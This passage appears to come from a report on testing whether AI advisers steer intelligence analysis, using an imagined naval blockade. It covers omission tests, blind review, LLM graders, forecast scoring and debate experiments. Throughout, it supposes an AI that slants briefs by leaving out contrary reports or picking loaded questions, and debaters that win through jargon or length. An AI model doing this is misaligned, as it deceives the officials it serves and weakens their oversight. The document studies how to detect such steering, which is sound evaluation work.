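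Both influences are also near zero when a model declines to give a verdict, as Sonnet and Muse did in nearly nine out of ten policy replies. Any published result should therefore report the share of replies without a verdict alongside the two influences. Ministers who receive a list of considerations but no estimate still have to decide about sanctions, and the choice of considerations can tilt that decision too.

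## Grading the analysis instead of the conclusion

Nobody can say today whether 60 per cent is the right estimate for the blockade, but a reviewer with the analyst's file can check whether the draft cites its sources, separates reports from guesses and includes the evidence against its conclusion. Pozniak and Sania recommend this approach for foreign policy, with evaluators examining the intermediate steps of an AI's work instead of waiting for the outcome.

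### The American standards

US intelligence agencies already grade their own analysis this way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, Congress passed a law requiring standards for analysis. These became Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Later amendments gave more independence to the ombudsman who hears complaints of bias and required annual training in the standards, but left the standards unchanged.

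The directive requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards:

| Standard | What it requires of the blockade draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe how good the reports on A's navy are, including whether A may have planted them |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of a blockade and explain the reasons for doubt |
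| 3. Information and judgment | Separate what an intercept says from what the analyst assumes about A's leaders |
| 4. Alternatives | Assess other explanations, such as a routine exercise |
| 5. Relevance | Explain what a blockade would mean for the ministers' own country |
| 6. Argument | Support each judgment and acknowledge significant contrary evidence |
| 7. Change | Explain any difference from the agency's earlier published estimates |
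| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the available information allows, and state it clearly |
| 9. Visuals | Use a map or chart where it makes the message clearer |

Several of these standards would help expose steering. If the agency had already published an estimate of 30 per cent, the seventh standard would require the analyst to explain the rise to 60, and the AI's suggestion alone would be a weak explanation. Under the eighth, analysts should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. An AI would therefore lose marks for listing considerations without reaching a verdict, as two of the models tested by Pradhan and colleagues usually did.

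The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words, as Kent wanted. "Unlikely" covers 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" covers 55 to 80. The analyst's move from 30 to 60 per cent would therefore change the draft's wording from "unlikely" to "likely". But if an AI moved an estimate from 56 to 79 per cent, the wording would still be "likely", so reviewers need to see the number as well as the word.

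### From standards to scores

Reviewers turn the standards into ratings using a 26-page guide. The guide isn't public, but *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) describes it. For eight of the standards, reviewers choose a rating of poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3) and add written comments. Two reviewers agree on the scores and a third checks them.

Accuracy is the exception. Its levels are "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how plainly a draft commits to a judgment, not whether the judgment is right. Reviewers can therefore complete the whole form without knowing whether A will blockade B.

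The guide does not say whether to combine the ratings. If reviewers add them up, the maximum across the eight numbered standards is 24, and a brief that scores zero for logic but full marks for everything else gets 21. Multiplying the ratings would give that brief zero, but would also give zero to an excellent brief without a chart. Van Gelder finds more merit in a rule Mark Burgman proposed, under which a brief is excellent overall only if its logic is excellent and everything else is at least good.

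An evaluator looking for steering has a good reason to keep the scores for each criterion separate, because a slanted brief is most likely to lose marks for its treatment of alternatives and contrary evidence. In a total, good marks for layout and sourcing would hide that loss.

### Breaking the work into tasks

A finished brief is the product of many smaller pieces of work, and Pozniak and Sania propose testing these separately. They list five example tasks, from research to monitoring an agreement, with suitable checks for each. They leave it to the evaluator to decide which checks can be made directly, which need experts and which questions to declare unresolvable. For the blockade, the result might look like this:

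| Task | Check directly | Ask experts | Treat as unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: map the actors, their interests and their constraints | Whether each claim has a source, and which items in the file are missing | Whether a missing item matters | What A's leaders privately want |
| Analysis: detect signs of escalation | Whether the reports' caveats survive in the draft | Whether a naval movement is a warning sign | The true probability of a blockade |
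| Strategy: generate policy options | Whether the list includes a non-escalatory option | Whether it covers the main trade-offs | Which option would have worked best |
| Execution: review the text of an agreement | Whether quotations are exact and every obligation is listed | Whether an ambiguous clause is dangerous | How A would exploit the ambiguity in a crisis |
| Monitoring: track whether A complies | Whether the AI flags sources that conflict | Whether a breach is serious | Whether A would have complied without monitoring |

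Each task also needs a card that specifies the scenario, the signals in it, the distortions, and when the AI should be uncertain. For the analysis task, a card might list 20 reports, two of them planted by A, and the conclusions that the other 18 cannot support. Pozniak and Sania would also make a person accountable at each point in the work, and would compare the AI's results with those of people working alone and people using the AI.

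The weakness of this scheme is that small biases can accumulate. Suppose an AI leans towards predicting a blockade when it selects reports, interprets them and words the draft, and each step multiplies the odds by 1.5. The estimated probability rises from 30 per cent to 39, then 49, then 59. A reviewer might accept each shift of about ten points as a matter of judgment, but together they nearly double the estimate. An evaluator therefore needs to test the whole analysis as well as each step.

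### A test for omissions

Selection is the easiest of these steps to measure. Suppose the file on state A holds 20 relevant items, of which ten suggest a blockade and ten suggest routine exercises. The AI's brief mentions eight items that suggest a blockade and four that suggest exercises. A simple measure is the difference between the shares it included:

imbalance = 8/10 − 4/10 = 40 percentage points

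A score of zero means the brief included the same share of the items on each side, and 100 means it included everything on one side and nothing on the other. Shares work better than raw counts because files often contain many more items on one side. If 18 items suggested a blockade and two suggested exercises, a brief that included nine of the first and one of the second would have covered half of each, and would rightly score zero.

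The imbalance can greatly change a reader's estimate even though every sentence in the brief is true. Suppose each item suggesting a blockade is 1.4 times as likely to turn up if A is planning one as if it isn't, and each item suggesting exercises is equally strong evidence the other way. In the full file the two sides cancel out, which leaves the analyst at 30 per cent. The brief has four extra items on the blockade side, which multiply the odds by 1.4⁴, or about 3.8. A reader who took the brief as a fair sample would therefore move from 30 to 62 per cent.

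One such brief is weak evidence against the AI. Picking 12 of the 20 items at random would produce a split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, about 17 per cent of the time. But three briefs in a row, on different files, would all lean at least this far towards the more alarming conclusion by chance only about once in 1,600 attempts.

Counting also gives a rumour the same weight as an intercepted order. Suppose experts weight each item from 1 to 5, and the weights on each side total 24. The eight blockade items in the brief weigh 2 each, so the brief covers 16 of the 24 points on that side, or 67 per cent. The exercises side has four important items, which weigh 18 in total, and six minor ones, which weigh 1 each. If the brief includes the four important items, it covers 75 per cent of that side and leans slightly towards exercises. If it includes four minor ones instead,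 the count is still eight to four, but the brief covers only 17 per cent of that side and leans towards a blockade by 50 percentage points.

The weight given to each piece of evidence should reflect how strongly it distinguishes a blockade from an exercise, and reports that all repeat one informant should share a single weight. Ministers should judge separately how bad it would be to miss a blockade.

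It is hard to set such weights in a way everyone will accept. Ish, Ettinger and Ferris (2021), at the research organisation RAND, met a similar problem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* when they modelled AI that picks out useful reports for analysts. They could measure the time an analyst loses to a useless report, but they found no defensible way to value a useful report the analyst never sees. They therefore calculated what share of the useful reports an analyst would find for a given amount of reading. They also found that a less accurate system can be more useful, depending on how much of its output people have time to read.

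An evaluator can likewise avoid relying on one set of weights. Several specialists on state A, none of whom work for the AI's developer, could read the file and set their weights separately before seeing the brief, so that nobody can choose weights to excuse or condemn it. The evaluator then calculates the imbalance under each set. If the brief leans towards a blockade under all of them, the finding is fairly secure. If the direction changes from one specialist to the next, the experts disagree, and the evaluator cannot blame the AI for that.

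### Blind review

Experts also need to judge the parts of a brief that nobody can count. They need the full file, because they can't tell from a brief with 12 well-cited items that it left out eight others. They also shouldn't know who wrote the brief, because a label could influence their grades, just as it influenced how readily the cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study took advice.

For the blockade, human analysts and the AI would write briefs from the same file, and an editor would give all the briefs the same layout. Each reviewer would read the file, note what a good brief should contain, and then rate the quality of the briefs in random order, recording which way each one leans. At the end, reviewers would guess which briefs came from the AI. If they guessed much better than chance, the review was not really blind. This process is slow, and Van Gelder points out that checking whether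 a report has dealt properly with the alternatives may be as hard as writing it.

Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019, *Better Together*) tested how reliable the ratings are. They had 15 people rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly shortened version of the US guide. The raters were humanities researchers and doctoral students with experience of marking essays. They practised together for two hours and then worked separately for four days.

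The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the reports rather than between the raters. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which counts as poor. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters, 0.77 for six and 0.90 for all fifteen.

A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

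reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.37, about seven raters are needed to reach a reliability of 0.8, and few agencies can spare seven specialists on one rival's navy. Marcoci and colleagues found an easier way to improve reliability. Dropping the standard on visuals raised it from 0.61 to 0.76 with three raters. The problems in their study were simpler than real ones and the raters were not intelligence officers, so agreement inside an agency could be higher or lower.

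The raters' comments are more worrying than the figures. They complained that the guide encouraged "box-ticking", because authors earned marks for separating facts from assumptions under headings even when they did it badly. One recalled a report that scored highly for its clear message although it did not address the question. Another objected that an author who explained a probability wrongly could lose more marks than one who didn't explain it at all. AI models are very good at producing headings, caveats and clear opening messages, so a guide with these faults would probably score them too highly. Adding raters would not fix this, because even fifteen raters who agree closely can all be making the same mistake.

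### Whether good method leads to good judgment

Grading the analysis is most useful if better analysis leads to better conclusions. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether highly rated reports contain more accurate predictions. But researchers have tested one of the best-known methods that agencies teach to improve analysis.

The analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH, is a method devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Analysts draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. They mark how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe.

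In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, and let the others work as they liked. The analysts had to estimate the probability that a captured man belonged to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probabilities, assuming that the characteristics were independent of each other. These were 46, 31, 15 and 8 per cent.

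Analysts who used ACH were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and those who did not were wrong by 21. Random answers would have been wrong by 33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and with 25 people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the margin of error runs from about two points better with ACH to 11 points worse, so any benefit is probably small. Both groups also gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100 per cent, averaging 177 with ACH and 154 without.

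Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which characteristics were informative. Their ratings of usefulness had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 for the other analysts, but this did not make their estimates more accurate. Mandel and colleagues did improve accuracy by adjusting each analyst's four figures to add up to 100, which reduced the average error for the whole group from 23 points to 15.

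*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined what the same analysts had written while they worked. With ACH, 36 per cent chose the right tribe, and without it 33 per cent did. But only 12 per cent of those using ACH took the tribes' population shares into account, compared with 52 per cent of the others. ACH includes no guidance on such background rates, and the tribes differed greatly in size, so the task was a hard test for it. The test was still fair, because an analyst who forgets how rare blockades are makes the same mistake.

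Only five of the 25 people in the ACH group relied solely on the evidence against each hypothesis, as the method requires. Nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own table. In those cases, a reviewer who graded the table would have graded something that did not produce the answer. The same could be true of the reasoning an AI sets out in a brief.

Four of the five analysts who scored the evidence consistently (80 per cent) chose the right tribe, compared with 31 per cent of those who did not. This hints that careful work leads to more accurate conclusions, though the consistent group was very small.

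Real evidence is rarely as precise as the tribes' statistics. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 Canadian graduates judged whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists, based on vague phrases such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. There was no right answer, so the researchers tested whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another and with that person's own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage, and people using it tended to treat uninformative evidence as if it favoured one side. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users counted two clues that always occurred together as if they were independent. The shared weights in the omission test are meant to prevent this error.

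These experiments tested only one technique, and Directive 203 requires an analysis of alternatives but not a particular method. The experiments are still good evidence that analysis can look more rigorous without becoming more accurate. How much this matters depends on the definition of harm. Under the outcome definition, a high grade for analysis is only weak evidence that an AI did no harm. A reviewer who finds that the AI hid contrary reports, however, has already shown harm under the process definition.

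### AI as the grader

Seven experts per brief is too many for routine use, so agencies will be tempted to have a language model do the grading, and some of the work suits it. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, says that to meet the third and fourth standards, an AI tool must cite its sources, mark exact quotations and keep facts apart from characterisations. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should state those facts before it says that the suspect drove "evasively". In the blockade draft, "A moved six ships" is a fact and "A massed its fleet" is a characterisation. An LLM judge can compare each sentence with the report it cites, and a person can quickly check the result.

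McMahon also requires alternative explanations to be plausible, with their weaknesses explained. Judging whether an analysis meets this requirement, or whether an omitted report mattered, takes knowledge of state A and not just of the text. This makes it harder for a model than counting manipulative cues, as Akbulut and colleagues' judge did.

Agreement between judges does not show that they are right. Pradhan and colleagues' two LLM judges nearly always scored replies within a point of each other, but the researchers had no human scores to check them against. On the directive's scale from 0 to 3, agreement within a point would mean little, because two judges picking ratings at random would be that close 62.5 per cent of the time. One of Anthropic's graders sometimes gave evasive replies credit for balance, much as a report that did not address the question earned high marks under the US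 guide.

Running one judge fifteen times is also not the same as asking fifteen people, because the formula for averaging raters assumes that their errors are largely independent, and a model tends to repeat its own errors. If the judge and the model that wrote the brief were trained on similar data, both may treat the same report as unimportant.

An agency can test a judge by giving it briefs with deliberate flaws. It could make three altered copies of each of 20 briefs that a panel of experts rated highly, one with a false quotation, one with an assumption presented as a fact, and one without the most important contrary reports. The judge gets the full file and grades every version. Suppose it lowers the relevant rating for 19 of the 20 false quotations but only 8 of the 20 omissions. The agency could then let the judge check quotations and have people check for omissions. The agency would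 have to repeat the test whenever it replaced the judge, and keep the altered briefs away from developers who might train a model to pass the test.

McMahon argues that the human analyst must remain responsible for the assessment, and that the directive needs updating to say so, since it does not explicitly address the role of technology. Even before that update, reviewers could mark down a draft that doesn't mention that an AI chose its source reports, because the first standard already covers the methods behind a judgment as well as its sources.

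### A good answer to the wrong question

A brief can meet all nine standards and still mislead its readers through its choice of question. Suppose ministers ask for a paper on the tension between A and B, and the AI writes about how soon A could impose a blockade, citing every source, weighing the evidence fairly and stating its uncertainty. But A may be moving ships to gain leverage in trade talks, and a paper on what A wants from B would have led ministers to consider concessions as well as sanctions. An omission test might miss this, because experts would judge each item's relevance to the question the AI chose.

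People can steer analysis in the same way. Curlee describes an indirect form of politicisation in which leaders signal the conclusion they want through the questions they choose and repeat, without ordering it. In January 2025, as a White House official, she passed on a request to assess whether Venezuela's government had directed a criminal gang to invade the United States. The wording closely matched the legal condition for using a wartime law from 1798. The analysts answered no, so a loaded question does not always get the desired answer. But the analysts knew who had asked it, whereas ministers who read the AI's paper on the blockade may not realise that anyone chose the question.

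To examine that choice, reviewers could read the ministers' request and the file before they see the brief, and write down the questions that a useful paper would answer. They can then check which of these the brief covers. They can also give the AI open requests about 40 crises and compare the questions it chooses with those chosen by human analysts. If the AI answers 34 of the requests with papers about threats and the analysts do so for 20, reviewers have found a tendency to focus on threats that no single brief would show.

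Including some reviewers from outside the agency helps. Curlee points out that the directive binds analysts but not their leaders, and that the Director of National Intelligence can rewrite it. Reviewers may be reluctant to propose a question other than the one their boss prefers.

An evaluator can test whether the choice of question affects the decision by giving one group of officials the paper on how soon A could impose a blockade, and another group an equally good paper, based on the same file, on what A wants from B. If far more of the first group recommend sanctions, the choice of question influenced their advice, even if both papers received full marks.

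## Testing on questions whose answers are known

Every reviewer can give a brief full marks even if it leaves ministers further from the truth. To find out whether an AI improves judgments or damages them, an evaluator can replace the blockade question, whose answer nobody can check, with one whose answer is known. Analysts answer it alone and then with the AI, and the evaluator counts how often the AI moved them towards the right answer and how often away from it. If the AI often moved them away, it would probably do the same on the blockade question.

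The substitute question can come from a past crisis, with the outcome hidden. It can also concern a near-term event chosen as an indicator of a distant one, or a public controversy that has a settled answer. The evaluator can also invent a world and control what happens in it. In most of these tests, analysts answer with probabilities, so the evaluator needs a way to score those probabilities.

### The Brier score

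The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the analyst says 60 per cent and the blockade happens, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. An estimate of 30 per cent would score 0.49 if the blockade happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything always scores 0.25.

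The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best (lowest) average score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the true probability is 40 per cent. An analyst who says so scores 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24 on average. If an AI persuades the analyst to say 60 per cent, the average becomes 0.4 × 0.16 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.28. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 20-point error. A ten-point error would add only 0.01, so small tilts barely change Brier scores.

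### How accurate intelligence forecasts are

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored forecasts from real intelligence reports. Fifteen analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic assessment unit made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of the reports, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened.

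The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and equals the score of someone who forecast that overall rate every time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities were from the actual frequencies. Most of the calibration error here was underconfidence. When the analysts called events likely, those events happened even more often than they had predicted.

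The 1,514 forecasts in this analysis were only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. A quarter of the judgments explained past or current events, and 15 per cent were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. They also left out forecasts without a number and forecasts with an ambiguous outcome, but including these would have raised the average score to no more than about 0.1. Leaving out conditional forecasts matters more here, because this method would not have scored the analyst's conditional forecast that sanctions would reduce the risk of a blockade to 10 per cent.

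The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose team won a large US forecasting tournament, suspected that many of Mandel and Barnes's questions were easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) points out that 96 per cent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead and that more than half earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0 or 0.01. Mandel and Barnes did have experts rate the difficulty, but only afterwards, and hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were. For example, if the deadline passes without a fatal clash between Chinese and Japanese forces in the East China Sea, a question about whether one would happen looks easy, although one nervous junior officer could have changed the answer. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare, so an evaluator should give the same questions to analysts with the AI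 and without it.

Later Canadian research found similar accuracy and underconfidence in forecasts that expressed probability only in words. For 2,013 such forecasts, Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted terms like "likely" into numbers. But Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretation of the words. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, people who estimated the probabilities implied by US reports gave figures that closely tracked their own forecasts. It is therefore safer for evaluators to ask the analyst for a number than to infer one from the draft.

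Officials who answer quickly do much worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time. The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 per cent of them would have scored better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

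An AI that persuaded all these officials to answer 50 per cent every time would have improved their average score to 0.250 without giving them any information about the questions. A milder version of this happened when the researchers gave some officials two minutes of reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. Those officials averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and 91 per cent of the improvement came from greater caution. An evaluator should therefore report discrimination separately, since it would fall to zero if everyone answered 50 per cent.

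### Why one outcome settles little

Suppose one analyst puts the risk of a blockade at 60 per cent and another puts it at 70. A blockade would favour the higher estimate by only seven to six, and the absence of one would favour the lower estimate by four to three.

Many outcomes together are more informative. Suppose an AI gives an estimate of 60 per cent on many separate questions, and the evaluator suspects that such events really happen 70 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, as in the displacement experiment, the number of resolved questions needed is:

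n = (1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 180

It takes even more questions to show that the AI made analysts' scores worse. If analysts would have said 70 per cent without the AI, and 70 is correct, their average Brier score would be only 0.01 better without it. The difference typically varies from question to question by about nine times that much, so an evaluator would need about 660 questions to detect it.

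Few policy fields produce that many outcomes. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* reports on a forecasting tournament that collected more than 150,000 forecasts from 743 people, but these covered only 199 events over two years. Recruiting more forecasters would not have produced more events. Only some of the 199 events would have had estimates near 60 per cent, and Mandel and Barnes found few forecasts between 40 and 60 per cent in the Canadian reports.

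People tend to judge a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker could have known, a mistake called outcome bias. Zeira won praise for keeping his nerve in May 1973, although the quiet that followed was weak evidence that he had judged Egypt correctly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* gives the example of a general who puts the chance of victory at 70 per cent and then loses. The loss could be due to a wrong estimate or to bad luck.

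Outcome bias can also distort grades for analysis. A reviewer who knows that the blockade happened may not mark an AI down for leaving out the eight reports of routine exercises. An evaluator can measure this bias with an invented case. All reviewers grade the same brief, but half are told that a blockade followed and half that it didn't. Any systematic difference between the two groups' grades is outcome bias. The simplest remedy is to have reviewers grade the brief before anyone knows the outcome.

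### Past crises with the outcome hidden

An evaluator could give analysts a disguised version of the evidence Israel had in early October 1973 and ask for the chance of war within a week. The evidence is as messy as in other real cases, but the evaluator knows that war came. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a study with a similar task, in which experts predicted the decisions in eight conflict situations and a structured way of using analogies raised their accuracy from 32 to 46 per cent.

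An AI's training data probably includes the outcome of a historical case. The AI might lead analysts to the right answer about the 1973 war only because it was trained on thousands of accounts of that war, and then mislead them about a current crisis.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model to ignore later events solves this problem. The study gave nine models 477 forecasting questions. The answers to 201 became known before the end of every model's training data, and the answers to the other 276 became known afterwards. The models did better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48 per cent of this advantage, and just 33 per cent on politics and geopolitics.

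The older questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek on events that happened after both models' training data ended. Inspecting the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem, because about 98 per cent of it did not mention later events.

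A question can also give away its own answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an evaluator in 2025 who asks a model to forecast, from the standpoint of 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the evaluator already has the answer, it must be no. Search tools can leak information too. When the researchers searched pages from before December 2018 for "wuhan", the city's virology institute featured prominently in the results, although it became world-famous only during the pandemic.

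A model can't remember events from after its release, but the newer the model, the fewer such events there are to test it on. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* excluded Claude Opus 4.7 from a test on past questions after finding that knowledge of the outcomes had leaked into its answers. Analysts may also remember outcomes, since they will have followed any major crisis of the past few months in the news.

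### Near-term indicators of a distant event

The evaluator can avoid both kinds of memory by asking about events that haven't happened yet, and can shorten the wait by choosing ones that will be settled soon. For the blockade, one indicator might be whether A's coastguard stops a foreign ship outside its own waters by March. In a master class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), Tetlock explains that good indicators are hard to write because the questions need an indisputable answer, which makes them small, but must also bear on a big policy debate.

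When an AI biases an analyst's answer to a big question, the bias is smaller in the analyst's answer to a related small question. Suppose that A has a 60 per cent chance of stopping a ship by March if a blockade is coming, and a 20 per cent chance otherwise. An analyst who puts the risk of a blockade at 30 per cent should put the chance that A stops a ship at 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32 per cent. An analyst who puts the risk at 60 per cent should put it at 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 per cent. An AI that raises the blockade estimate by 30 points therefore raises the ship estimate by only 12. The number of questions needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so detecting 12 points takes about six times as many questions as detecting 30.

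The indicator also tests only part of the reasoning. An AI could forecast coastguard incidents perfectly and still persuade analysts that each one is stronger evidence of a coming blockade than it is.

### Disputed claims with a settled answer

Some questions divide the public even though researchers have settled them. These questions are useful for testing influence because people have strong opinions about them, as analysts do about the blockade, and the evaluator can still check whether their answers are correct.

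Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views on the pandemic and half were sceptics. They first judged a claim true or false. In some sessions they then questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for an answer that was wrong about half the time. In others, they questioned two AIs that argued for opposite answers. Afterwards they judged the claim again. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments:

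| Participants | Single adviser, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4 → 55.9 | 64.2 → 71.1 | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 59.3 → 64.3 | 62.0 → 69.0 | 4.7 |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over the single adviser was larger among mainstream participants (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points) because the single adviser made mainstream participants less accurate. The lead among sceptics was not statistically significant.

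Because the claims had known answers, the researchers could separate helpful persuasion from harmful persuasion, which a displacement experiment cannot do. When a single AI adviser argued for the right answer, participants who had started with the wrong one switched in 75 per cent of sessions. Participants who had started with the right answer still switched in 51 per cent of sessions when the adviser argued for the wrong one.

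Debates can also exploit weaknesses in human judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about a detective story in which one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had altered either the correct or the incorrect side to exploit such a weakness, by making it longer, adding jargon, using logical fallacies or anchoring readers on an early claim. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the altered side, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each technique for any of these estimates to be statistically significant.

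Ordinary debates would probably show a smaller effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Participants identified the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. This difference may come from the stories rather than the speaking order. There were only four stories, and the same side always spoke first in each, so the two in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier.

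The two studies are compatible, since Rahman and colleagues found that two opposing advisers were better than one, and Liu and colleagues found that style can still affect which adviser people choose. A second AI that argued against the first would probably protect the blockade analyst from some errors, but the wordier or more technical of the two might have an advantage regardless of the evidence. Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others, but only 30 per cent identified it.

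### A slant that helps

A slanted AI does not necessarily make its users less accurate. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with the help of different versions of GPT-4o. People with a politically partisan assistant performed better, engaged more with the task and showed less bias in their evaluations than people with a neutral one. The benefit was larger when they encountered views opposed to their own. Participants gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much.

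These results depend on tasks that researchers could score. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which Democrats and Republicans unknowingly discussed political questions with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Those tasks concerned personal opinions and decisions, so researchers could not score a shift towards the model's side as an improvement or a mistake.

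An evaluator who finds that an AI has high own influence therefore cannot assume that it makes analysts less accurate. The benefit may arise because people check what an assistant says when its opinion is obvious. If so, the benefit may disappear when the slant is hard to see, as in a draft that omits eight reports without saying so. Under the authority definition, a helpful slant could also count as harmful if ministers had asked for a neutral assessment and did not know they were getting a slanted one.

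### Discernment and the willingness to say yes

Two AIs can leave analysts with the same overall accuracy but different errors. Signal detection theory, which began as a way to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two causes of error. One is poor discernment, the inability to tell real cases from false ones. The other is the threshold, which is how much evidence a person wants before saying yes. The formulas use the hit rate H, which is the share of real cases a person recognises, and the false alarm rate F:

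d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a lower c means the person needs less evidence to say yes.

Suppose analysts judge 200 invented files, of which 100 describe real preparations for a blockade and 100 describe routine exercises:

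| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 69 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 153 |
| With an AI that lowers the threshold | 84 | 31 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 153 |
| With an AI that weakens discernment | 60 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 137 |

A count of correct answers would miss the lower threshold completely, even though it nearly doubles the false alarms.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found this pattern in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. When the AI recommended an answer, c fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on what else the screen offered, while accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between groups. A version that helped people explore the evidence without recommending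 an answer had no significant effect on c. Participants who knew more about the task had better discernment, but their thresholds were not detectably different.

These participants were very reluctant to say yes when they worked alone, so a lower threshold may have been more sensible. Security officials tend to err towards yes. In the survey of NATO allies and partners, some officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 questions with opposite versions like these, the two average estimates added up to 110 per cent rather than 100. An AI that recommends "yes" when asked whether A is preparing a blockade would push officials in a direction they already favour.

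### Counterfactual questions and worlds that can run again

None of these tests can check the analyst's claim that sanctions would reduce the risk of a blockade from 60 to 10 per cent. An evaluator can treat part of it as a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of a blockade if ministers impose sanctions. If they do, the evaluator can give the forecast a Brier score, but otherwise has to discard it.

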